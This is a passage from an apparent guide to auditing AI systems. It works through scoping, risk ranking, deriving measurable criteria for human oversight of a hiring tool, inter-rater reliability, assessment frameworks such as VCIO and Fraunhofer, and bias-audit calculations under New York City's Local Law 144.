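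Research on incidents does not settle whether technical or governance failures cause more of them, because researchers can classify the same incident differently. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. But a biased tool that nobody checked would count as an AI failure for Hoffmann and as a governance failure for Eticas. Hoffmann concludes that either the available testing methods are not good enough or companies do not use them properly, but the sample does not show which.

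*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) comes closer to supporting Eticas. In 77.1% of 480 incidents, the study found no evidence of the post-launch monitoring that the AI Act requires. However, it relied on keyword searches of public reports, so a company that monitored its system privately could count as failing. The sample starts in 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act. It also contains only failures, so it cannot show whether systems that worked well had better monitoring.

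Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, studied 202 privacy and ethics incidents and found widespread harm from poor organisational decisions and legal breaches. Better evidence may take a while. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes AI incident analysis as being at an early stage, and *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) notes that it tends to document the harm rather than the design decisions behind it.

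The Eticas claim is plausible but unproven. It is a good reason to include governance in the scope, which the Dutch audits of 2022 also support, but it doesn't justify skipping testing, since a process audit alone can miss bias.

### Frontier developers and the error of judging by one component

For frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues propose a shorter list of four risk categories:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks and fraud
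- unintended system behaviour, such as an AI system that permanently deletes important files
- information security, such as the theft of a model or of user data
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except incidents that did not involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. This test is fairly easy to pass, since "unintended behaviour" could include almost any accident. They deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Discrimination is not one of the four categories either, so the list would be a poor starting point for the hiring tool.

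Their advice on the object of the audit applies more widely. They warn against the "abstraction error", in which someone examines one part of a company and treats the result as a verdict on the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved product, while the company runs a riskier one internally or for particular customers.
- The model stays the same, but the company loosens a filter or connects a new tool, so the audited configuration is no longer the one in use.
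- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that works through many steps.
- The public product is secure, but the files that contain the model are not. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the product's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, systems, computing hardware and governance. Such an audit requires deep access and, at the higher levels of assurance they propose, takes several years. It would be out of proportion for the hiring tool. They accept that an audit can focus on one component if its conclusions take the larger context into account.

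### Ranking issues when money is short

Few audits can cover everything. Eticas reports that even its comprehensive assessments usually include ten to thirty of the subcategories on its list, less than half the total. Davis and colleagues found that auditors most often use a risk assessment to decide what to examine.

A simple method is to put in whatever the law requires, then rate each remaining issue from 1 to 3 for how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, and multiply the two. With invented figures, the result for the hiring tool could look like this:

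| Issue | Question for the hiring tool | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Do some groups get lower rankings without good reason? | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Human oversight | Do recruiters read applications before the employer rejects them? | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Accuracy | Do the scores reflect who is qualified? | 3 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Transparency | Can rejected applicants find out why? | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
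| Accountability | Who approves new versions and answers complaints? | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Privacy | Who can see applicants' answers, and for how long? | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Security | Could an attacker change the scores? | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Effects on society | Do many employers now reject the same people? | 3 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Robustness | Does an unusual CV layout change the score? | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
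| Misuse | Could a recruiter use the tool to screen out older applicants? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Covering all ten issues would take 80 days. With a budget of 50 days, the auditor can cover the first six in 45 and keep five in reserve. The reserve lets the auditor adjust the scope when new issues emerge, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can push a severe but unlikely harm down the list. Security ranks below privacy here, although a successful attack could be worse than most privacy problems. For any issue with a severity of 3, the auditor should look for a way to cover it that takes less work, such as reading the report of a recent security test, or else explain why the audit leaves it out.

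The ratings are also guesses. Counting incidents in the AI Incident Database is a poor way to improve them, because the database depends on journalists, and Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents less spectacular harm. Complaints, logs and interviews about the tool itself are more useful. Applicants should have a say in the ratings, since they may care more about explanations than a manager does.

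### A scope statement for the hiring tool

The auditor should write down the scope before testing. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), a claim about an AI agent is auditable only if its policy, scope, records and decision rule are in place before the check. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026), which deals with AI built into operating systems, explains that without a fixed boundary, nobody knows how much a clean test result covers, and the result can give false reassurance.

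For the hiring tool, the statement could read:

> This audit is meant to help the New York employer decide whether to keep using the hiring tool. It covers version 4.2 with the employer's settings, the 2,000 applications from the past year, and how recruiters used the scores. The issues are human oversight, accuracy, transparency, accountability, privacy, and discrimination by sex, race and age. The auditor will interview eight recruiters, four employees of the software company and twelve rejected applicants. The auditor chose the issues, and both companies commented on a draft. The conclusions will no longer apply if the software company changes the model or the employer changes the score needed for an interview.

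The exclusions go next to it:

| Not covered | Reason | What the audit cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| CVs in German | The employer received none | Whether the tool suits the German employer |
| Ranking of disabled applicants | The employer does not record disability; the auditor will ask applicants about barriers instead | Whether disabled applicants get lower scores |
| Original training data | The software company refused access | Why any gap between men and women arose |
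| New security tests | Another firm tested the tool in September; the auditor will read its report | Whether that firm missed something |
| Effects across employers | This needs other employers' data and 15 more days | Whether the same people lose out everywhere |
| Robustness and misuse | Both scored lowest in the ranking | Whether odd layouts or ill-intentioned recruiters distort the results |

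The third column prevents the German employer from reading more into a good verdict than the audit supports.

### How scope goes wrong, and how a reader can tell

The auditor may test a different version of the tool from the one in use. The company might supply a test copy with stricter settings, or update the tool a week after the test. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner in official tests than on the road. A reader should compare the version number, settings and dates in the report with those of the tool in use, and check how the auditor confirmed that they matched. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that reports also name the changes that would make the findings obsolete.

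The scope may also leave out the riskiest use. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that if an audit covers only use "within reason", someone has to decide what is reasonable. The software company could argue that it tells recruiters in its manual to treat the scores as advice, and so exclude rejections that no human has reviewed. Yet in the earlier sample, nobody had opened 29 of the 200 rejected applications. A reader can spot this by comparing the exclusions with how customers actually use the tool and what people complain about. It is also a warning sign if the audit excludes an important use but gives an unqualified verdict.

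If nobody asks the people a system affects, the auditor may never learn of some of the problems it causes. Starbucks used an algorithm to plan shifts around the expected number of customers. It saved the company money, but Hoffmann reports that workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their hours varied widely. The algorithm could still have passed an audit of how well it predicted customer numbers. The audit report should list whom the auditor interviewed and, ideally, which issues those people added. If the list for the hiring tool contains only managers and engineers, the auditor probably worked from the company's idea of what could go wrong.

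Finally, the auditee may have set the audit's scope itself. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A reader should check who chose and paid the auditor, who asked for each exclusion, and whether the auditor was free to widen the scope.

Reports rarely disclose the terms on which evaluators worked. Staufer and colleagues rated 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed various details. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators examined, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Some of these reports came from the developers themselves, so a low score does not prove that a company restricted an outside auditor, but readers cannot rule it out. To check, they can ask the auditor for the first draft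 of the scope and compare it with the final version.

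## Turning a requirement into criteria an auditor can check

The scope of the hiring tool's audit includes human oversight, but it doesn't define how much oversight is enough. To determine that, the auditor has to derive audit criteria from the governance requirement. This takes a series of choices, and the auditor should write each one down so that a reader who disagrees can see which choice they disagree with.

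### Deriving a criterion

Suppose the software company and the New York employer renew their contract after the dispute between Ames and Brandt. The new version contains this sentence:

> From 1 March, the employer shall ensure effective human oversight of the hiring tool's recommendations, keep records of it, and explain a rejection to any applicant who asks.

The auditor first works out who owes what, to whom and when. The employer has all the duties here, so an auditor who examined only the software company would have nothing to check. The employer owes these duties to the software company under the contract, although the applicants benefit. The first two duties apply continuously from 1 March, and the third only when an applicant asks. The contract sets no deadline for the explanation, so the auditor has to get the companies to agree on one or report that it is missing.

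Next, the auditor splits the sentence into single duties. Otherwise, an employer that kept perfect records but never explained a rejection would get a finding of "partly met", and nobody would know what to fix. "Effective human oversight" needs splitting too. A recruiter has to look at the application before the rejection goes out, recognise a wrong recommendation, and have the authority to overrule it. An employer could meet any two of these duties and fail the third. The earlier sample of 200 rejections is evidence only about whether recruiters looked at applications before the rejections went out.

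The property at stake in the second part is the recruiters' ability to recognise wrong recommendations, and the auditor needs an indicator, something measurable that reflects this property. The auditor can plant recommendations known to be wrong and count how many the recruiters overrule. This is more informative than how often they overrule the tool in general. If they overrule 2% of recommendations, they may be approving almost everything without thinking, or the tool may be right 98% of the time. The time they spend on each application is not much better as an indicator, because a recruiter can leave a CV open while doing something else.

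The choice of indicator can decide an audit's result. ProPublica criticized COMPAS because its false positive rate, the rate at which it wrongly flagged people as likely to reoffend, was higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that the program's scores were calibrated, meaning that the same score indicated the same risk in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show how much depends on the definition of fairness an audit specifies.

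The auditor also needs a threshold. It could come from a law or a standard, or from measuring how well experienced recruiters do without seeing the scores. The auditor could also work out how much harm each possible threshold would allow. Last year, the panel judged 680 applicants qualified, and the tool ranked 272 of them too low for an interview. If recruiters caught 90% of such mistakes, about 27 qualified people a year would still miss out on an interview, and if they caught 80%, about 54 would.

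Suppose the two companies choose 80%, while a group of former applicants asks for 90%. The auditor records both numbers and who proposed them, because the employer has an interest in a low threshold. Finally, the auditor names the evidence before collecting it and links the criterion to the words it came from. The complete record could look like this:

| Entry | Criterion 2 of 3 on oversight |
|---|---|
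| Source | Contract, version of 1 March: "effective human oversight" |
| Duty | The employer owes it to the software company from 1 March |
| Property | Recruiters' ability to recognise wrong recommendations |
| Indicator | Share of planted wrong recommendations that recruiters overrule |
| Threshold | At least 80%, which both companies chose before the test; applicants wanted 90% |
| Evidence | List of planted cases, recruiters' decisions, system logs |
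| Left to other criteria | Whether recruiters open every application (1); whether they have authority to overrule (3) |

### Fifty planted mistakes

To test the criterion, the auditor takes 50 of last year's applications from people the panel judged qualified and gives each a low score. The auditor changes the names and mixes these applications with 450 ordinary ones. The recruiters review them all in a copy of the tool, so that no real applicant loses an interview. They overrule 31 of the 50 wrong recommendations, or 62%. The threshold is 80%, so the finding is "not met". Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since the 95% confidence interval for 31 out of 50 runs from about 48% to 74%.

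If recruiters missed real mistakes at the same rate, about 103 of last year's 272 would still have lost their chance. But the rate in the test may differ from the rate in their daily work. The auditor may have planted applicants whose qualifications were unusually obvious, in which case recruiters would miss more of the real mistakes. Or the recruiters may have made less effort because they were using a test copy, in which case they would miss fewer.

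The auditor also has to check how recruiters treated low scores that were correct, because a recruiter who overruled every low score would catch all 50 mistakes without being able to tell right scores from wrong ones. Suppose the ordinary applications included 200 from unqualified people with low scores. If the recruiters overruled 20 of these, they were recognising many of the mistakes. If they overruled 124, the same 62% as for the mistakes, they were treating qualified and unqualified people alike, and their decisions added nothing to the tool's.

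The test also doesn't explain the 19 misses. If two recruiters account for 14 of them, those two may need training. If most happened late in the day, the workload may be too high. Some recruiters may have noticed the mistake but expected trouble from a manager for overruling the tool, which would be a problem with their authority rather than their ability to spot mistakes. The auditor can find this out by interviewing the recruiters soon after the test.

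### Five marks of suitable criteria

ISAE 3000, the international standard that accountants follow for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, names five marks of suitable criteria. A criterion for the hiring tool could fail any one of them:

| Mark | What it requires | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The result helps readers decide | "Every recruiter has watched the training video" |
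| Completeness | It leaves out nothing that could change readers' decisions | "Recruiters overrule at least 80% of planted mistakes", with no limit on overruling correct recommendations |
| Reliability | Different auditors reach similar results in similar circumstances | "Recruiters review applications carefully" |
| Neutrality | It does not favour one side | "Recruiters overrule at least 80% of mistakes that the employer has selected" |
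| Understandability | Readers can understand the result | "Recruiters achieve a d-prime of 1.5", a statistical measure of how well people tell two things apart |

The criterion in the planted test is incomplete. The auditor could fix it by adding that recruiters must not overrule more than 15% of correct recommendations. The qualities that make a criterion suitable can also conflict, since each added condition makes it more complete but harder to understand. Under ISAE 3000, balancing them is a matter of professional judgement.

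Accountants can normally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law, or from a recognised body that followed an open process. Auditors who write their own criteria have to show that the criteria are suitable and make them available to readers. "Appropriate oversight" by itself would not be a suitable criterion, because ISAE 3000 excludes vague descriptions of expectations.

### Trying out a criterion on two auditors

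An auditor can measure a criterion's reliability before the audit. Suppose the first criterion on oversight is "a recruiter reviews the application before the employer rejects it". Ames and Brandt each receive the same 40 rejected applications, with the logs and the recruiters' notes, and judge them separately.

| | Brandt: met | Brandt: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Ames: met | 24 | 4 |
| Ames: not met | 4 | 8 |

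They agree on 32 of the 40, or 80%. But each of them passes 28 applications, or 70%, so they would often agree even if they judged at random. Both would pass an application 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the two auditors cover:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

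A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means full agreement. By a common rule of thumb, 0.52 is "moderate" agreement. The estimate comes from only 40 applications, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The percentage alone can mislead when nearly everything passes. If Ames and Brandt had each passed 36 applications and again agreed on 32, they would still have agreed 80% of the time. But kappa would have been −0.11, slightly worse than chance, because they would never have failed the same application.

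The eight disagreements are more useful than the score. Suppose that in six of them a recruiter had the application open for less than five seconds, which Ames counted as a review and Brandt did not. They rewrite the criterion so that the recruiter must open both the CV and the questionnaire and record a reason that refers to at least one of them. They then judge 40 new applications, because they have already discussed the old ones. If they now agree on 38 and each again passes 70% of the applications, kappa rises to 0.88.

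A high kappa shows that the auditors read the criterion the same way, but their shared reading could still be wrong. If Brandt had adopted Ames's reading, they would have agreed just as well, and both would have counted a two-second glance as a review.

### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

Several published methods cover parts of this work. One is the VCIO model, which the AI Ethics Impact Group introduced in *From Principles to Practice*, a 2020 report from the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern, such as transparency. A criterion defines when the value is fulfilled, for example through "disclosure of origin of data sets", so it is usually broader than an audit criterion. An indicator is a question, such as whether the developer has documented where the data came from. The observables are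 the possible answers, in this case ranging from comprehensive logging with version control to no logging.

According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung report, people have to negotiate the lower levels rather than deduce them from the higher ones, because each level involves a new value judgement. In one example, townspeople drink from a lake and others fish in it. Both groups want good water, but low phosphate is better for drinking water than for the fish. Whoever sets the phosphate limit therefore chooses between the two groups, even if the limit looks purely technical.

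Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, turned the model into a specification for VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. An assessor grades each indicator from A to G, converts the grades to scores from 0 to 6 and rounds their average to get the criterion's grade. Some indicators are "negative anchors", which means that a G on one of them gives the whole criterion a G. Without an anchor, a criterion can fail one indicator completely and still get a C, because three As and a G average 1.5, which rounds to 2. This could not happen in the maturity matrix of Kim and colleagues, where the weakest rating determines the result. The specification sets no minimum grade, so a buyer or regulator has to choose one.

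The indicators on human oversight mostly concern design and documentation. If a human makes the final decision, as with the hiring tool, the assessor can skip the questions about other kinds of oversight. The assessor then checks only whether the company has documented the expertise users need to judge the results, and how much effort users need to understand the system and work with it. With a good manual and a simple screen, the hiring tool could get an A for oversight even though recruiters missed 19 of the 50 planted mistakes.

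The fairness section has a similar gap. One indicator is whether the company has committed to a definition of fairness. To get an A, the company has to develop the definition with the people affected, follow it throughout the life of the system and publish it. But either Ames's definition or Brandt's could earn an A, so the grade does not show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand add a level of principles between values and criteria. A value describes a desirable state, while a principle guides someone's actions, which brings the auditor closer to establishing who must do what. They developed indicators for a robot that investigates radiological hazards and for a program that swaps faces in images. They conclude that even a good blueprint needs adapting to each use. An auditor therefore cannot simply copy the indicators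 from a similar system.

### A risk catalogue, assurance cases and mapping tables

The assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, begins with the damage a system could do. The assessor rates the need for protection as low, medium or high in six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Areas with a low rating need no further work. Reliability can never be rated low, because if errors did not matter, a program that produced random results would be just as useful.

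For each remaining area, the assessor identifies the risks, sets objectives and derives criteria from them. The assessor also has to justify each metric and target range. The catalogue sets no general thresholds, because a limit that suits one system would be too strict or too lax for another. For example, software that reads handwriting can make more mistakes when it suggests words than when it verifies signatures on contracts. The assessor then uses documents, test reports and process descriptions as evidence to reach a conclusion on each area and then on the whole system. Each criterion has a code that lets a reader trace it to its area and risk.

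Under this catalogue, the assessor can accept an unmet criterion if the gap is within reasonable limits and unavoidable because of a conflict with another aim. The employer might argue that recruiters could catch more than 62% of mistakes only by also overruling many correct recommendations. That may be true, but an assessor who excuses the failure should say so in the report, or the 80% threshold will mislead readers.

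Assurance cases come from safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation. An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the hiring tool, the claim could be that recruiters recognise at least 80% of wrong recommendations. If the employer's evidence is that all recruiters passed a quiz after their training, the argument assumes that the quiz resembles real applications. Once that assumption is written down, an auditor can challenge it and ask for a planted test instead.

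The case may be unreliable because the people who write it already believe the claim. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. In his official review of 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had weakened the work on its safety case. One precaution is to have someone outside the team list what would make the claim false, such as recruiters learning to spot the planted applications.

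A mapping table, also called a crosswalk, lists passages in two standards that cover similar topics. It saves work, because an auditor who has checked access logs for one standard can often reuse the evidence for the other. But it does not produce criteria, because two clauses can match without being testable. For example, "appropriate oversight" and "suitable supervision" match almost perfectly, but an auditor cannot test either of them. A match, like a link in the Eticas taxonomy, only suggests something for the auditor to follow up.

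Mappings also go out of date. The VDE specification defines an AI system by reference to Annex I of the proposed AI Act, which listed AI techniques. In the Act that the EU adopted in 2024, Annex I lists product laws instead. An auditor who looked up the reference in the adopted Act would not find the list of techniques, so the record of a criterion should include the version of its source.

### Requirements for robustness audits

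In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived requirements from research literature and then asked practitioners about them. These "meta-requirements" apply to the design of a robustness audit, not to the AI system itself. Robustness here covers changes in operating conditions as well as unusual input.

The researchers began with 2,890 publications. Two of them screened the titles and abstracts, read 606 publications in full and kept 88, of which 74 passed a quality check. One researcher then collected passages about auditing, grouped them and drafted the requirements, and a second reviewed the work. Each requirement had to be clear, cover only one thing, be traceable to its sources and be something an auditor could assess. They ended up with 43 requirements in 16 categories.

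In July and August 2026, the researchers invited 1,720 people they had found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the requirements from 1 to 5. They received 128 usable responses with 5,504 ratings, of which 81.2% expressed agreement. They called a requirement "strongly supported" if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it. Of the 43 requirements, 41 met both conditions. The other two, on giving priority to the people most exposed to failures and on making a model more robust during training, narrowly missed the 75% threshold.

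The respondents also wrote 586 usable comments. Most led to clearer wording or narrower scope, and two led to a 44th requirement, which covers models, data and services from outside suppliers. An auditor who cannot examine one of these has to state in the report how that limits the conclusion.

The survey is better evidence that the list of requirements is acceptable than that it works. Checking data quality had 87.5% support, but few people would object to it, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that such desirable topics encourage favourable answers. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced. More than half were between 18 and 24, and only 42 of the 128 reported having worked on robustness audits or assessments. Nobody has yet used the requirements in a real audit or tested whether they lead different auditors to similar conclusions. The researchers propose both as future work.

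The two people who screened the publications agreed on 96.2% of titles and abstracts, with a kappa of 0.88, and on 94.2% of full texts, with a kappa of 0.74. Kappa fell more sharply than the percentage because the agreement expected by chance was higher in the second round, about 78% compared with 68%. These figures support the selection of the literature, but not the reliability of the requirements.

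An auditor would still have to break down some of the requirements. The monitoring requirement covers four duties, despite the rule that each requirement should deal with one thing: tracking indicators, applying thresholds, sending alerts and triggering a new assessment. The human participation requirement covers defining when people review or override decisions. One respondent warned about "rubber-stamping", but an auditor could confirm that the employer had defined the recruiters' role without learning whether they catch mistakes.

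The study is most useful for formulating claims that an auditor can check. "The system is robust" is too vague, but an auditor can test whether an image classifier keeps a stated accuracy on images with a stated amount of added noise. Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies to set common rules for supporting such claims, but not to prescribe one test or threshold for every system.

The five approaches compare as follows:

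| Approach | Starting point | Indicator | Threshold | Link to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCIO | A value; no named duty-holder | Ready-made questions | Grades without a pass mark | From value to observable |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Damage the system could do | Suggested metrics | The assessor sets and justifies it | A code for each criterion |
| Assurance case | A claim | Whatever supports the claim | Part of the claim, if the writer includes one | The argument |
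| Mapping table | Two existing standards | None of its own | None of its own | Its main purpose |
| Robustness requirements | Research literature | Left to each audit | Left to each audit | From requirement to publications |

None of them gives a threshold for effective oversight by recruiters. For the hiring tool, an auditor could use the Fraunhofer catalogue to find the risks and justify the threshold, then set out the reasoning as an assurance case. The VCIO questions are useful for catching forgotten topics, but the grades are a poor substitute for a test.

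### Whether measurable criteria displace the value

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose recruiters learn that planted applications never mention a street address. They overrule these and catch 95% of the planted mistakes in the next audit, but they handle real applications no better than before. The employer might also cancel a weekly meeting about difficult cases because no criterion covers it, which would make oversight worse even as the score improved.

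The measure can also change what people mean by "effective". If the word comes to mean 80%, the employer can tell each of the 54 qualified people who still lose their chance that oversight worked as it should. On this view, a contract that says only "effective" is better, because an applicant can still argue about what the word requires.

But vague words don't protect applicants well. Brandt accepted a committee that met once a quarter as oversight, and nothing in the old contract ruled that out. Someone has to choose what counts, and if the threshold is written down, applicants can at least see that it allows 54 lost chances and argue for 90%. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI safety. Much research there still assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", so developers cannot prepare for the test and outsiders cannot dispute its result.

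Auditors can make a criterion harder to game, even if they publish it, by keeping the planted cases secret and changing them for each audit. They can also combine indicators that are hard to improve together by cheating, such as the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters overrule and the share of correct ones they overrule. An employer can still neglect whatever nobody measures.

Another reply is to let auditors report that oversight seems ineffective even when an employer meets every criterion. This keeps the audit tied to the original value, but it brings back the personal judgement that criteria are meant to limit. How much judgement to allow depends on whether gaming of the criteria or disagreement between auditors is the bigger risk. A number works reasonably well for recruiters' ability to catch mistakes, but to judge whether a rejection letter treats the applicant with respect,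 a written description that two auditors have tried out on real letters is probably better than a score.

The objection is strongest when a threshold stays in place for years and nobody remembers why it was chosen. If a court later rules that 80% is not "effective", the auditor can use the criterion's record to trace the number back to the clause and see that applicants had asked for 90%. The companies can then raise the threshold without renegotiating the contract.

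## Worked example: New York City's bias audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law prescribes a calculation, so auditors can skip much of the work of deriving criteria. *Null Compliance* describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. However, the law largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them.

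### What the law requires

An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The details are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the rule, this is the case if the employer does any of the following:

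- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

Whether the law covers the hiring tool depends on how the employer uses its score. If recruiters read every application and the score is one of several equal factors, the employer can conclude that the law does not apply. But the New York employer apparently relied on the score alone for the 29 rejected applications that nobody had opened, so it would struggle to claim an exemption.

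The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not be employed by the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

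For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median of all applicants. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor can exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the ratios, but must justify doing so.

The data normally come from past use of the tool. Several employers can pool their data, and an employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The auditor can use test data only if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, a term the rule does not define.

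The employer publishes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It also reports how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

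Neither the law nor the rule sets a pass mark. In one of the rule's examples, a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* shows how an auditor can turn this law into criteria. It defines a *criterion audit* as an independent external evaluation that uses criteria to assess whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or other normative framework. The criteria and at least some of the results must be public, and the auditors need standardised training and accreditation.

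The audit has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to learn how the system works and how people use it. For the hiring tool, the auditor would ask who sets the score needed for an interview.
2. **Documents.** The auditee submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more if necessary and forms a first opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching the software company repeat its calculation of the impact ratios.
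4. **Report.** The auditor publishes the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The auditee may check the draft for factual errors and important omissions.
5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate that states whether it passed or failed.

The criteria for the New York law use indirect verification, so the auditee does the calculations. Half of the 14 criteria have a basis in the law or the rule:

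| Criterion | What the auditee has to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q.A | Which tool it analysed | Implied by the law |
| Q.B | Which data it used | Rule |
| Q.C | Which groups the data cover | Rule |
| Q.D | What counts as a positive outcome, if it uses selection rates | Rule |
| Q.E | How it defined the selection or scoring rate | Rule |
| Q.F | Which group had the highest rate | Rule |
| Q.G | The impact ratios of the other groups | Rule |
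| Q.H | A significance test that follows federal guidelines | Added |
| G.A | Who is accountable for the risk of bias | Added |
| G.B | What that person's or committee's duties are | Added |
| G.C | That they carried out these duties before the audit | Added |
| R.A | A completed risk assessment | Added |
| R.B | That the assessment identifies risks of bias | Added |
| R.C | That it evaluates them properly | Added |

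Q stands for the quantitative analysis of disparate impact, G for governance and R for risk assessment. Disparate impact means that a practice burdens one group more than others, whatever its purpose.

Some of the first seven criteria also have sub-criteria that add requirements. The auditee has to justify any ratio below 0.8 and estimate the uncertainty of every ratio. The data may not go back more than a year, whereas one of the rule's examples allows an employer to use three years' worth.

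### Whether the additions are justified

One reason for the additions is that checking the calculation alone can miss how bias arises. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* gives the example of a tool that shows candidates in pages, where those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. If the risk assessment reveals this, the auditor can check whether the impact ratio accounts for it. This is a good argument for a risk assessment, because without one the auditor might accept a ratio that is calculated correctly but ignores the effect of page placement.

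The case for the governance criteria is weaker. It rests on guidance from regulators and on the experience of the people who wrote the framework, who found that companies need a designated body to manage bias effectively. They don't compare companies with and without one. They all work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits and has more work to sell when the list of criteria is longer. But stricter audits can drive customers to a more lenient auditor, so the company also has a commercial reason to keep its audits less strict.

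The additions also conflict with the definition of a criterion audit. Because a system has to satisfy every criterion to pass, an employer that publishes accurate ratios but has no risk assessment would fail the audit, even though it had not broken Local Law 144. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* acknowledges that the law does not require governance, and that a tool can be used legally even if it fails the audit. An auditor can avoid misleading readers by giving separate conclusions on the law and the extra criteria.

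Even the stricter criteria do not set a minimum impact ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.67 can pass if the auditor accepts the auditee's justification.

### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose the auditor looks only at the New York employer's sales jobs. Over the past year, 200 men and 150 women applied for them, and the hiring tool ranked 60 of the men and 30 of the women high enough for an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67.

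To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor calculates z, the gap divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. The tool selected 90 of the 350 applicants, or 25.7%, so:

z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.257 × 0.743 × (1/200 + 1/150)) ≈ 2.1

If the tool were equally likely to select men and women, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100. By convention, statisticians call a result significant if z is above 1.96.

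With a tenth of the applicants, 6 of 20 men and 3 of 15 women, the ratio is the same but z is only about 0.7, and a gap this large would occur by chance about half the time. For samples below 30, criterion Q.H specifies Fisher's exact test, which works better with small numbers. The difference is not significant under that test either.

| Applicants | Impact ratio | z | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
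|---|---|---|---|
| 20 men and 15 women | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.20 to 2.24 |
| 200 men and 150 women | 0.67 | 2.1 | 0.45 to 0.98 |
| 1,000 men and 1,000 women (all jobs) | 0.70 | 4.6 | 0.60 to 0.82 |

The ratio describes what happened to these applicants. In the first two rows, women advanced at two-thirds the rate of men, which is below four-fifths. The z value helps the auditor decide whether to expect a gap among future applicants too. With 350 applicants, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. With 35, there are too few applicants to tell, which is different from finding no bias. If the tool had selected one more woman in this smaller group, the ratio would have been 0.89.

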